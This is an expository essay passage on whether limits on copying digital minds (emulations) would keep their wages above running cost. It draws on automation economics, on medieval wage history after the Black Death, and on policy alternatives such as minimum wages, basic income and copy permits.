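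Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. These estimates allow for the possibility that regulation or a preference for human service will protect people. He gives no such estimate for AGIs, which in his account end up earning only what it costs to run them.

Some of the obvious objections to Barnett are about human workers and don't carry over to emulations. For example, wages rose after the power loom replaced weavers, so perhaps AI is one more kind of capital that makes human work more valuable. Like Cowen's argument about smart machines, this fails for emulations because they can do the human's part of the work too.

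It also seems odd to fear starvation in an economy that has reached the limits of technology and can make almost anything. Barnett largely agrees, and is optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity. But a copy that starts life with a debt and no shares has only its wage to live on, unless somebody gives it similar support.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee wages above subsistence either. It is the principle that two parties gain when each does what it is relatively best at and they trade, even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that the gain may be too small to live on.

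### When full automation raises wages

The economist Philip Trammell tried to show how little theory alone settles, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (February 2025). Full automation raises output enormously and cuts the share of it that goes to wages, so wages can move either way. The result depends on how well machines replace people and on what happens to output when labour and capital both double:

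| If labour and capital both double, output | Machines replace people well but not perfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages may rise or fall | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | wages may rise or fall |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Only one of the six cases reliably lowers wages. Barnett commented under the post that its conditions were almost exactly his own, so he and Trammell disagree about which row of the table will apply. Trammell prefers the middle row, because the owners of natural resources now receive only a small share of output, but he limits this to economies not too far from today's. An economy with thousands of times as many workers would be very far from today's, which favours Barnett's view in the long run.

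Even in the middle row, human wages can fall towards zero if capital that produces without people improves much faster than capital that helps people work. Owners then move their money into the capital that doesn't need people, leaving workers with few tools.

The table is about human wages, and its favourable cases are not good for copies, as one of Trammell's examples shows. Firms can use capital either as equipment or to build robots that work exactly like people, and doubling all inputs doubles output. He compares the arrival of the robots to growth in the human population, which need not lower wages if equipment keeps pace. If a robot takes a lot of capital to build, human wages even rise, because most of the new wealth goes into equipment.

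But firms divide their capital between robots and equipment so that it earns the same return in both. Robots and humans earn the same wage, which therefore equals what the capital in a robot would have earned as equipment. A robot that had to rent its own body would spend its whole wage on rent, however high that wage was.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. A worker's wage converges to what the computing needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. If computing is valuable enough, a person could live comfortably on this wage, since people need food and shelter rather than computing. A copy needs that computing to run, so its wage would only cover its running cost.

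A high wage is not the same as a wage above running cost, and much of the literature on automation deals only with the first. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as capital, so their model has no machine wages, only a return to whoever owns the machines. In one of their simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year. Workers still receive about two-thirds of output, because every task is essential and theirs are the ones that have not become cheap. This result requires automation to be gradual and always leave some tasks to humans. An emulation can by definition do what its original does, so it would leave only tasks that call for a living human.

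Economist Anton Korinek's *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) treats both humans and artificially intelligent agents (AIAs) as agents, whereas conventional economics treats machines as objects. In his framework, both absorb scarce resources in order to survive, according to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* from the Darden School of Business. This suits digital minds, whose subsistence is the cost of running them, and it implies that they would compete with humans for resources such as energy and land. The agents that produce more from a given amount of a resource, and need less of it to live and multiply, can outbid the others for it.

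### How long copies could earn more than their running cost

In all these models the rent disappears because somebody can always make another copy. The rent could last for a time without a legal limit if something else restricted copying.

Copies' wages could stay above subsistence if productivity grew fast enough to offset the growth in their numbers. Human wages rose after the Industrial Revolution partly for this reason. With a land exponent of 0.1, a population of copies that doubled every year would need productivity to rise by about 7 per cent a year just to keep wages steady. Over a century this would multiply productivity a thousandfold, which may be possible, but over a thousand years it would multiply it by about 10^30. If the population doubled every month, productivity would have to more than double every year. Faster progress would also make each new copy more profitable, so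 people would make more of them. Productivity could therefore stay ahead for long only if something else slowed copying, most likely a shortage of hardware.

**Building hardware is slow.** This can keep copies above subsistence until factories catch up with demand. Making ten thousand times as many copies requires the stock of suitable computers to double a little over thirteen times, which takes about 27 years if it doubles every two years and just over a year if it doubles every month. The new copies could work in the factories and shorten the wait. A shortage raises hardware rents, so only early copies that owned their machines, or had long leases at the old price, would keep the difference between their wages and the cost of making and powering the machines.

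An emulation may have a skill that copies of other people can't match, but her own copies have it too. Her wage stays high only while she declines to make more of them and no one else's copies enter her market. That might last many years for rare talents, but probably not long for ordinary jobs, which thousands of people could be scanned to do. If customers prefer human workers to copies, that advantage could last as long as the preference does, but it wouldn't raise the copies' wages.

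## How human wages rose above subsistence

No one has copied a worker yet, so there is no direct evidence about what a limit on copying would do. But the record of human wages covers centuries in which population grew, collapsed and grew again. Drawing on that record, a column on History News Network recommended fewer births as the best way, other than a plague, to raise pay. If fewer births do raise human wages, a limit on copying might raise the wages of digital minds.

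### England after the Black Death

Bubonic plague reached England in June 1348. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death rate there at around 55 per cent, and the average for 274 places across Europe at about 40 per cent. The plague killed people but left land, livestock, buildings and tools intact. It seems to have struck towns roughly at random, regardless of their size or trade. This makes it close to an experiment in removing workers from an economy.

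Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, compared the wages of unskilled English building workers, adjusted for prices, with estimates of the population between 1250 and 1860. They found these broad movements:

| Period | Population | Real wage | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1300 | grew | fell | no growth |
| 1300–1450 | halved | rose substantially | no growth |
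| 1450–1600 | recovered | fell | no growth |
| 1600–1800 | grew | partly recovered, then stagnated | about 2% a decade |
| 1810–1860 | grew fast | rose sharply | about 5% a decade |

England had almost exactly the same population and wage in 1630 as in 1300. If English workers had become more productive in the meantime, the same number of them would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow during those three centuries and that wages changed because the population changed.

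They describe the link with a formula much like the one for the lawyers:

*w* = *k* × *A* × *L*^(−α)

where *k* is a constant, *A* is productivity and *L* is the number of workers. To estimate α, they compared wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, on the assumption that the plague outweighed everything else that changed in those years. The result was 0.70. At that value, halving the number of workers raises the wage by 62 per cent. Halving the number of lawyers in the earlier example raises it by 41 per cent.

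A limit on copying would probably have a weaker effect on wages than the plague did, because the survivors of 1348 inherited the ploughs and barns of the dead. In the example with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, removing half the workers and leaving everything else in place raises the wage by 32 per cent. If those workers had never existed, investors would have built less capital. With half the workers and half the capital, the wage is only 7 per cent higher.

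The English wage gain lasted a long time because the population recovered slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. At that rate, a previously stable population would take 120 to 235 years to double. They estimate that it took more than a century to recover half of a plague loss, and two earlier studies they cite put the figure at 107 and 431 years. Wages in a Malthusian economy could therefore stay well above their usual level for many generations, though the English gain had disappeared by about 1600.

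The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Jedwab and colleagues point out that the wage records come mainly from large building projects and large farms and omit the hours people worked. Income per head in England rose less than wages did. Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2024), in *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages*, found that farm workers received most of their pay in goods until the late fourteenth century, which a series of money wages would miss. According to Humphries and Weisdorf, in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, women servants did not share in what historians call the "golden age" of labour. John Munro's *'Money Matters'* criticises the historian Michael Postan for explaining late medieval wages by population alone and ignoring changes in the money supply.

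In Spain, real wages fell after the plague and kept falling until the end of the century, even though there were fewer workers. One explanation, reported by Jedwab and colleagues, is that Spain was a frontier economy with plenty of land and too few people to work it, so the survivors gained little from extra land and lost trade and the benefits of specialised work. A smaller workforce raises wages when something workers need, such as land, is scarce. For copies, the scarce input would probably be energy or hardware. If neither were scarce, a limit on copying would do little for their wages.

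### The Statute of Labourers

English employers tried at once to stop wages from rising. The king's council froze them in 1349, and Parliament followed in 1351 with the Statute of Labourers. Its preamble, in Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Statute of Laborers, 1351*, describes servants as unwilling to work "without taking excessive wages". The statute required them to accept the wages customary in the twentieth year of Edward III's reign, just before the plague. *The Statute of Labourers, 1351* allowed no more than two and a half pence for threshing a quarter (eight bushels) of wheat. Workers had to swear twice a year to obey. Except for people from a few named counties and border regions, they could not leave their villages for summer work if they could find work at home at the legal rate.

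The ban on leaving supported the wage ceiling, since employers have to raise wages only if workers can go elsewhere. Prices rose by 27 per cent between 1348 and 1350, so a worker whose money wage stayed the same could buy about 21 per cent less. Jedwab and colleagues report that real wages fell by about 20 per cent over those two years.

The Internet History Sourcebooks Project calls the statute a "vain attempt". Jedwab and colleagues think it held money wages down very effectively in the 1350s and less so afterwards. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore measured the plague's effect from the 1360s, and found that wages responded strongly by then. So the statute seems to have delayed the rise in wages by about a decade.

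The effect of such rules is clearer in Florence, where the authorities let wages rise in the city but not in the countryside. The real wages of unskilled workers in the city rose by 87 per cent in two years. Farm labourers had to buy food at inflated prices, and their real wages fell. The authorities fined those who left their farms to look for other work.

### Late marriage

In much of north-western Europe women married late, although Malthus expected couples to marry earlier when wages rose. In 1965 the statistician John Hajnal described this European marriage pattern, in which women west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste typically married in their mid-twenties and a sizeable minority never married. *How the West “Invented” Fertility Restriction* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2013) estimates that the pattern reduced births by about a third between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries.

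An invented example shows how a few years' delay could have such a large effect. Suppose a married woman has a child every two and a half years until she is forty. If she marries at 21, she has 7.6 children on average, and if she marries at 25, she has six. If 15 per cent of women also remain single and childless, the average across all women falls to 5.1, a third below 7.6.

In the Malthusian model, population grows until births and deaths balance, and the wage at that point is called subsistence. Late marriage raises this wage by reducing births, so families can live permanently above bare survival as long as the custom lasts. Hanson's values limit for emulations works in the same way, since their population stops growing when too few minds think copies are worth making at the going wage.

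Voigtländer and Voth argue that scarce labour led to late marriage. After the plague there was plenty of land and few people, so landowners turned from grain, which needs many workers, to livestock, which needs more land. Women were relatively better at tending animals than at ploughing, and farmers hired them as live-in servants, who stayed single until their mid-twenties. Better work for women therefore led to later marriages and fewer births, which helped to keep labour scarce. In a 2011 version of their paper, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that pastoral farming raised women's age at first marriage by more than four years. If they are right, a fall in population could sustain itself without a law to enforce it.

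Edwards and Ogilvie (2022), in *Did the Black Death Cause Economic Development by ‘Inventing’ Fertility Restriction?*, reject this theory. They say that women in medieval England did not have to be single to do pastoral work, so an increase in such work gave them no reason to delay marriage. They also deny that the English figures on pasture and marriage age support the theory. Voigtländer and Voth (2022), in *Reply to Edwards and Ogilvie*, accuse them of misunderstanding the argument, misreading the historical evidence and making basic statistical mistakes. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *The Black Death and the origin of the European marriage pattern*, answer that historical demographers disagree about when the pattern began and that the data before about 1540 are too fragile to settle the question.

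The most serious objection is that nobody has reliable marriage ages for the generations just after the plague, because English parishes began to keep registers of marriages only in 1538. Late marriage may have begun after the plague, or it may already have been customary. The evidence that it existed later is much stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

Researchers also disagree about whether late marriage made Europe richer. Dennison and Ogilvie (2014), in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, analysed 4,705 demographic observations from 39 European countries and found that the most extreme forms of the pattern were associated with economic stagnation. Sarah Carmichael and three colleagues objected in *The European Marriage Pattern and Its Measurement* that age at marriage is a poor measure of the pattern, and that what matters is how marriage responds to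 changes in economic conditions. Dennison and Ogilvie (2016), in *Institutions, demography, and economic growth*, replied that the causes of European growth lay elsewhere.

Dennison and Ogilvie's result counts against the idea that late marriage sets off growth. It counts less against the Malthusian claim, which is about the level of wages, because wages can be fairly high without rising. Either way, late marriage would be an odd model for a copying limit, because it came about through custom and the decisions of many households and employers, and no ruler fixed a number of births to raise pay.

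Higher death rates may also have kept wages up. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama describe another argument by Voigtländer and Voth, that richer survivors bought more goods made in towns, which drew people to the towns. Death rates were higher there than in the countryside, so the population recovered less and incomes stayed higher.

### Faster progress and smaller families

Before industrialisation, places with more productive land had denser populations but not higher incomes, and incomes did not tend to rise over time. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor gathered this evidence in 2011, and Jedwab and colleagues summarise it as support for Malthus's view that better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, likewise found no trend in English real wages before 1800, although he dates the end of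 technological stagnation to around 1640.

Productivity grew for much of the eighteenth century, yet wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Friedrich Engels thought capitalists had kept the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues think population growth is enough to explain the fall. More workers were sharing the same land, which offset most of what better methods added. Steam power then weakened the effect of population growth on wages. Coal replaced energy that people had previously taken from the land, so land mattered less in production and each additional worker lowered wages by less.

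In England, wages rose sharply after 1800 while the population roughly doubled in fifty years. Women in England and Wales still had nearly five children each in the 1870s, and the average did not fall to about two until the 1930s. Workers had therefore been getting richer for decades before families became much smaller. This is evidence against the view that people had to limit their numbers before wages could rise, though it doesn't show that wages could have kept rising indefinitely if families had stayed large.

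Oded Galor and David Weil proposed an explanation for the later fall in births. While technology changes slowly, parents who earn more have more children. Once it changes quickly, schooling raises earnings more, because educated people adapt more easily to new methods. Parents then spend more on each child and have fewer of them. The better-educated children speed up technical progress, which makes schooling more valuable still. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two.

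Productivity had to grow only slowly to offset the effect of population growth on wages. If real incomes are twice the level at which the English population would be stable, the population grows by 3 to 6 per cent a decade. With α at 0.7, this lowers wages by about 2 to 4 per cent a decade, which productivity growth at the same rate would offset. English productivity grew by about 2 per cent a decade for two centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

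### Scarce labour in eastern Europe

Labour also became scarce in Russia and Poland–Lithuania, and landowners there made peasants into serfs, who owed work or payments to a lord and could not leave. Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, had become serfs a century later.

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar explained why scarcity could have this effect. Moscow was at war for about half the years between 1492 and 1595, and during one of Ivan the Terrible's campaigns it reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms. It could not pay such an army from taxes, so it gave soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But after 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better land, and so many peasants left the centre of the country that the soldiers had too few people to work their land.

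Suppose, with invented figures, that a peasant can grow 20 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 10 to live. A landowner who offers 12 sacks loses the peasant to a neighbour who offers 14. The bidding ends at about 20, which the peasant could grow by farming for himself, and the landowner is left with nothing. If the law forbids the peasant to leave, the landowner can take 10 sacks and let him keep 10. The grain and the number of workers are the same in both cases. Domar thought Russian labour was productive enough to yield such a surplus, because serfs survived and even multiplied while working for themselves half the time or less.

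Evsey Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. In Russia, the largest landowners could attract peasants by offering protection, so they wanted peasants to remain free to move. The poorer soldiers wanted to ban peasants from moving, and so did the peasants' own villages, because those who stayed had to pay the taxes of those who left.

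In the lawyer example, a limit of 100,000 copies creates a rent of 18 dollars an hour per copy. A copy keeps that money only if it can take its work to someone else. A peasant could walk away at night, but a copy cannot leave a machine unless somebody transfers its state to another one. To be free to leave, it would therefore need a right to that transfer and hardware to run on afterwards.

Debt could also tie a copy to its backer. The Russian historian Vasily Klyuchevsky thought that peasants became serfs mainly because they owed their landlords more than they could repay. Other historians put more weight on laws against moving. Domar notes that if debt had held the peasants in place, the government would hardly have needed to forbid them to leave. A copy that starts life in debt for its hardware would have the same reason to fear its creditor, and perhaps to fear a contract with its clan.

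Domar admitted that his theory does not explain England, where labour was just as scarce after the plague but serfdom declined. He suggested that English landowners were too divided to bring it back, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted this banned. Serfs also resisted, and the revolt of 1381 was partly a response to lords who tried to extract their old dues. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) cites the historian Robert Brenner's 1976 objection that places with comparable plague deaths ended up with very different institutions. It also says Domar claimed that the Black Death caused eastern serfdom, but his paper attributes Russian serfdom to wars and migration two centuries later.

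Later work supports a modest version of Domar's argument. Klein and Ogilvie (2018) studied serfdom in Bohemia and concluded that economic conditions, along with politics, helped shape it. Conning, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, also considers who initially owned the land. If a lord owns all the land, a peasant has no farm of his own to go to, even if the law lets him leave. For copies, the counterpart of land is hardware. If a few firms owned every suitable computer, a copy might have no better offer elsewhere, even with a full legal right to leave.

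Domar also described how serfdom could end without reform. If population keeps growing, the free wage eventually falls to subsistence, and a free worker then costs hardly more than a slave. Owning people becomes pointless, although some owners may keep slaves for prestige or because they are reliable. The workers become free but poor. Hanson gave much the same reason for expecting little slavery among emulations.

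### What changes when workers can be copied

People had time to become more productive before their numbers caught up. England's productivity needed to grow by only a few per cent a decade to keep wages from falling as the population grew. If copies doubled in number every year, their productivity would have to grow by 7 per cent a year with the land exponent of 0.1 used earlier, and by 62 per cent a year with England's exponent of 0.7. Steam power somewhat eased the scarcity of land for human workers, but copies run on energy, so they would be the heaviest users of whatever replaced land.

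Copying also reverses the tradeoff Galor and Weil describe between having more children and educating them well. Each additional child needs its own education, so parents who want well-educated children have a reason to have fewer. An emulated lawyer's copies already have her education, so the more she spends on training, the more copies she wants. The rising value of skill would therefore make clans of copies larger, although it helped to make human families smaller.

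Many emulations might still prefer to make few copies of themselves, as most parents now prefer to have few children. In humans, this preference can hold down a country's population for generations. But selection would favor emulations that agree to be copied for low pay, and their copies would soon outnumber the emulations that declined.

There is good medieval evidence that fewer workers can earn more, at least where land is scarce and they are free to move. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a deliberate limit. The plague cut the English workforce by killing people, late marriage spread through custom, and modern parents chose smaller families for their own reasons. Governments did pass labour laws in these episodes, but the Statute of Labourers and the laws that bound Russian peasants were meant to stop workers from benefiting from their scarcity. China's one-child policy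 is closer to a copying limit, because the state limited how many children people could have.

A government that limited copying would also have to enforce the limit continuously. England took centuries to replace the people it had lost, and wages stayed high in the meantime. But if the 100,000 lawyers in the earlier example could double their number every month, there would be 10 million of them less than seven months after the limit lapsed, and their wage would be 2 dollars.

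## Minimum wages, basic income and cheap comforts in place of a limit

A limit on copying is necessary for digital minds to live well only if nothing else could let them live well. Governments can also help badly paid workers by setting a minimum wage, shortening the working day or paying everyone a basic income. Digital minds might live well on very little, or own enough not to depend on wages.

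### A minimum wage

If copying is free, the contract lawyers' wage falls to their running cost of 2 dollars an hour. If a government requires clients to pay at least 20 dollars, clients hire 100,000 lawyers, because the work of one more is worth less than that to them. A copying limit of 100,000 leads to the same wage and the same number of jobs. The minimum wage also limits copying, because backers stop paying for extra copies once they see that those copies can't find work.

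If clients become willing to pay twice as much for any given number of lawyers, the wage rises to 40 dollars under the copying limit. Under the minimum wage it stays at 20 dollars, and there is work for 400,000 lawyers. If clients will pay only half as much, the wage drops to 10 dollars under the copying limit, while the minimum wage puts 75,000 lawyers out of work.

A minimum wage does most harm if it is introduced after many copies are already working. If 10 million copies are working as lawyers, 9.9 million of them would lose their jobs, and each would still cost 2 dollars an hour to run. Keeping them all running would take 19.8 million dollars an hour, about ten times what the remaining 100,000 lawyers would earn between them. Their owners could switch them off and keep the files, perhaps for good. It would be kinder to slow them down. At a thousandth of normal speed, each would experience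 less than nine hours of life a year, but running all 9.9 million would cost only about 20,000 dollars an hour, which a 1 per cent tax on the working lawyers' wages would cover.

The minimum wage would also have to apply to hours as the copy experiences them. Hanson told io9 that a typical office emulation might run a thousand times faster than a human, and running the lawyer in the example at that speed would cost 2,000 dollars for each hour on the clock. If copies could work as self-employed lawyers who charge a flat fee per contract, they would have no employer to pay them the minimum. Fees would then fall until they earned 2 dollars an hour, unless the government also set a minimum price for contracts.

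The bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he complained that Hanson ignored minimum wages, safety laws and taxes, which also affect pay, along with the number of workers. Hanson replied that if such policies raised wages a lot, they would "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all". Hughes agreed, and compared the policies to the laws that sent children to school instead of to the fields, which gave parents less economic reason to have children. He was also willing to control the reproduction of uploads directly, so he wasn't offering minimum wages as a way to avoid a limit.

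Hanson's main practical objection was that people would evade a minimum wage. Suppose an upload costs 1 dollar a year to run and the minimum wage is 100 dollars a year. John Smith, himself an upload, needs 10,000 workers for a new business. Hiring them legally would cost him a million dollars a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself would cost 10,000 dollars plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. Hanson thought inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product must have needed. Governments would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad, which both men thought would take global governance. A government that could do all this could enforce a copying limit directly.

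Hughes answered that countries don't abandon labour law just because some employers break it, and he expected computers to make enforcement cheaper. He said he broke the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but a smart road could fine every speeding driver. Hanson still found it hard to imagine that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. A 20-dollar minimum in the lawyer example is exactly ten times the running cost. Hanson gave no calculation for the tenfold limit, and the true limit would depend on how hard it is to hide a computer.

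### Time off

Hughes also suggested a maximum working week of 50 hours and a rule that uploads must spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. The 50-hour limit alone could leave copies with no free time, because an employer could pause a copy at the end of each shift and restart it for the next. The 30 per cent rule avoids this by guaranteeing that copies also run for their own purposes.

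Under that rule, a copy has to earn enough in seven hours of work to run for ten, so the wage settles at 2.86 dollars. Using the same demand curve as before, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Wage per paid hour (dollars) | Copies running |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.00 | 10 million |
| 30 per cent of running time free | 2.86 | 7 million |
| Half of running time free | 4.00 | 5 million |
| Minimum wage of 20 dollars | 20.00 | 100,000 |

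With this demand curve, a rule that frees a given share of each copy's time reduces the number of copies by the same share. It also gives employers much less reason to cheat, because ignoring the 30 per cent rule saves 30 per cent of labour costs, while ignoring the minimum wage can save 90 per cent. Hanson's argument about evasion is therefore much weaker against time off than against high pay.

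### A basic income for every copy

Hughes supports a guaranteed basic income and cites Hans Moravec's proposal to extend Social Security to everyone as robots take over human jobs. Shulman and Bostrom consider what would happen if digital minds had at least as strong a claim to such an income as humans.

Suppose a government has 100 billion dollars a year to share equally among digital minds. If a million minds qualify, each gets 100,000 dollars. Running a copy all year at 2 dollars an hour costs 17,520 dollars, so each would have more than 80,000 dollars left. If the number of recipients doubles every month, the stipend stops covering a copy's running cost after about two and a half months, when there are 5.7 million recipients. After ten months there are a billion, and each gets 100 dollars, enough to run for fifty hours.

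Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be much cheaper to keep than people, so an equal stipend would stop covering a human's needs before a digital mind's. If the government instead spent the money wherever it did most good, nearly all of it would go to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might give a digital mind a year of life. They conclude that a government could avoid both outcomes only by favouring humans over minds that need the money more, by restricting copying, or both. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already argued that a guaranteed income with unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt, even if the economy grew spectacularly. Settling space at the speed of light wouldn't prevent this, because the number of copies could grow exponentially and the resources within reach could not.

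A government might instead promise each copy a fixed sum, whatever the total cost. But wages would then fall below running cost. If every copy receives 1 dollar an hour, making more copies is profitable until the lawyers' wage falls to 1 dollar. By then there are 40 million lawyers, and each still has only the 2 dollars an hour it costs to run. The government spends 40 million dollars an hour, and the benefit goes to clients, who get their contracts drafted for half the price. If the stipend is more than 2 dollars, copies are worth making even if they do no work, and their number grows until the money runs out or the cost of hardware and energy rises to match the stipend.

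One proposal in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* would keep copying from draining a basic income by paying the income to clans. A clan would get the same amount whether it had one member or a billion, so making copies would bring it no extra money. If 100 billion dollars a year were split equally among a million clans, each clan would get 100,000 dollars. A clan of five could support all its members comfortably on that, while each member of a clan of a thousand would get 100 dollars a year.

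Another commenter asked what would happen to copies that had grown apart from their clan and wanted to leave. If each of them could start a new clan with its own income, the fund would drain as before. The proposer suggested limiting the number of new clans, rather than copies, with a yearly quota based on economic growth. The others would wait or run very slowly until a place came free. Someone else objected that most minds would live in the large clans, which would have the least money per member. Paying clans would therefore protect the minds that copied themselves little but leave most copies poor.

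### What life at running cost might be like

A copy doesn't need a high income if its running cost covers a good life. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson accepts that emulations would work much of the time, but they would not suffer the hunger and sickness of human poverty. Machines would do the dullest work, leaving most jobs at least modestly challenging. Since nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would be less humiliating than it is in rich countries now. Hanson told io9 that virtual surroundings of "spectacular quality" would cost little compared with running the brain that enjoyed them. Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book, thought most emulations in the scenario were too comfortable to need charity.

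A commenter on Caplan's 2011 Econlib post imagined robots on subsistence pay that would work for half the day and spend the other half as Emperor of the Galaxy. Simulating the galaxy would cost little, but copies that rested less would do the same job for lower pay. Even poor copies could therefore afford beautiful offices, but not much free time.

Slow retirement is an exception. Running at a thousandth of normal speed costs about 17.50 dollars a year, and savings of 350 dollars at 5 per cent interest would pay for this indefinitely. A copy that earned 10 per cent more than its running cost could save that much in 1,750 hours of work. Hanson said the main risks were low interest rates and upheavals such as wars and revolutions. Retired copies would also lose touch with the world, since each day they experienced would last nearly three calendar years.

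Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designed minds could also get more enjoyment than humans do from the same resources. They argue that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal or mating can gain it as much. Designers could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. They could also build minds that want very little, such as the paper's example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Whether that mind has a good life depends on one's theory of welfare. Some philosophers don't count satisfying an unreasonable desire as a benefit, and many people would hesitate to call a life good just because it had met such a modest ambition.

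Bostrom is much less confident than Hanson that competition would leave room for enjoyment. In the 2004 paper he describes a future in which the most successful workers do "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Friendship, jokes, games and music helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but might not help an emulation compete. People now use some of these activities to show that they are healthy, clever or rich, but an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might provide better evidence for less money.

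Bostrom, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an online excerpt from *Superintelligence*, argues that pleasant surroundings would be a poor guide to how emulations feel. Owners could adjust their emulations' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, and would choose whichever mood made the emulations most productive. That mood might be what he calls "joyful eagerness", which would give emulations wonderful lives, or it might be a sullen, anxious determination not to make mistakes. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill who will get no break for another 49 years and will then die.

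Most people in surveys say they are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom doesn't find this very reassuring. People may have evolved to be cheerful partly because cheerful companions were popular, and an owner who only wants contracts drafted may have no use for cheerfulness. He also thinks competition might eventually produce workers that feel nothing. When a commenter on Econlib suggested removing self-awareness from emulations, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this and leave the rest working.

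Neither writer knows which mood would be the most productive. Hanson has the better case for early emulations, because engineers who can copy a brain without understanding it may not be able to change its moods without spoiling its work. Bostrom's worry becomes more serious as engineers learn more. It also applies to minds that own themselves. If a contented lawyer drafts 5 per cent fewer contracts than an anxious one, she can't live on a wage that only just keeps the anxious one running. At 20 dollars an hour she could afford to be contented, because she would lose only a dollar an hour.

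A copying limit could therefore protect her mood, provided she controlled her own settings and kept her pay. But a law against running copies in states of misery could also protect it. If the law made every copy 5 per cent less productive, the wage would settle at about 2.11 dollars and there would still be 9.5 million lawyers. Inspectors would have to recognise misery in a running program, which might be harder than counting copies.

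Bostrom's 2004 paper proposes a similar policy of taxing ways of working that squeeze out enjoyment and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. He argues that a single country couldn't keep this up, because countries that cared only about output would outgrow it. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could do so. A 5 per cent handicap is easier to bear than a 90 per cent one, but it still compounds over many rounds of growth.

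### Copies that own capital

At 5 per cent interest, a copy with 350,400 dollars can pay its running cost without working. It can choose whatever job and mood it likes, and a fall in wages makes no difference to it. If it makes nine copies of itself and divides the money equally, each of the ten has a tenth of what it needs and must earn the rest.

A copy that owned only the machine it runs on would not be much better off. In the lawyer example, half of the 2-dollar wage pays for the hardware. A lawyer who owns her machine keeps this dollar, but she needs to save it to replace the machine when it wears out. She does gain some security, because no landlord can evict her.

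Rapid growth could also reduce what copies that live on their capital can buy. If a copy spends all its interest while the world economy doubles every year, its share of the world's wealth shrinks about a thousandfold in ten years. It can still buy as much as before if prices don't change, but the price of energy might rise. In the earlier example with fifteen times as many workers, it rose more than sixtyfold. To be safe, a copy would need to own part of the energy supply rather than just lend money at a fixed rate.

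Bostrom doubts that property would protect such minds forever. More productive rivals might steal from them or persuade governments to pass laws that favoured the rivals. The owners' values might also drift over many generations, until their descendants gave up leisure for growth. In *Superintelligence* he describes humans who live on their savings without working but are very poor. According to the reading group's guide, such poverty is unlikely as long as people own some investments, keep most of them and don't multiply too much. Similar conditions would apply to copies, but each family would only have to limit its own copying, since copying by others wouldn't reduce its savings.

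Capital is therefore an alternative to a limit for minds that have it and can keep it, because they can live well however many copies other people make. But unrestricted copying mostly produces minds that start with a loan and a job, and they would get capital only if someone gave it to them or the law required it. Until then, such a copy earns only its running cost, and its welfare depends on what that money buys. If work at that wage is pleasant, no limit is needed. If it isn't, laws on free time and mood might make it bearable while leaving millions of lawyers at work. Raising the wage to 20 dollars leaves 100,000 of them, whether the government limits the copies or sets their pay.

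## Endowments, permits and taxes on making copies

A basic income runs out if anyone can create new people to claim it. Governments could avoid this by requiring anyone who makes a copy to provide for it, obtain a permit for it or pay a tax on it.

### The population-control dilemma

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how governments should change their priorities if machines come to outperform people at almost everything. On population, they start from the fact that people in rich countries can have as many children as they like, and the state steps in when parents fail to provide. This system would soon collapse if parents could make any number of digital children and some wanted many more than others did. The argument only requires children who can't earn a living, but they add in a footnote that minds that work can also end up at subsistence,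 as in Hanson's scenario.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that societies must choose between two options. They can accept population controls, requiring would-be parents to meet certain conditions before creating new minds. Or they can accept the risk that vast numbers of minds will get only the minimum they need to do their jobs, work as hard as possible, and end as soon as they stop paying for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues prefer the controls, especially if the most productive workers turn out not to enjoy their lives.

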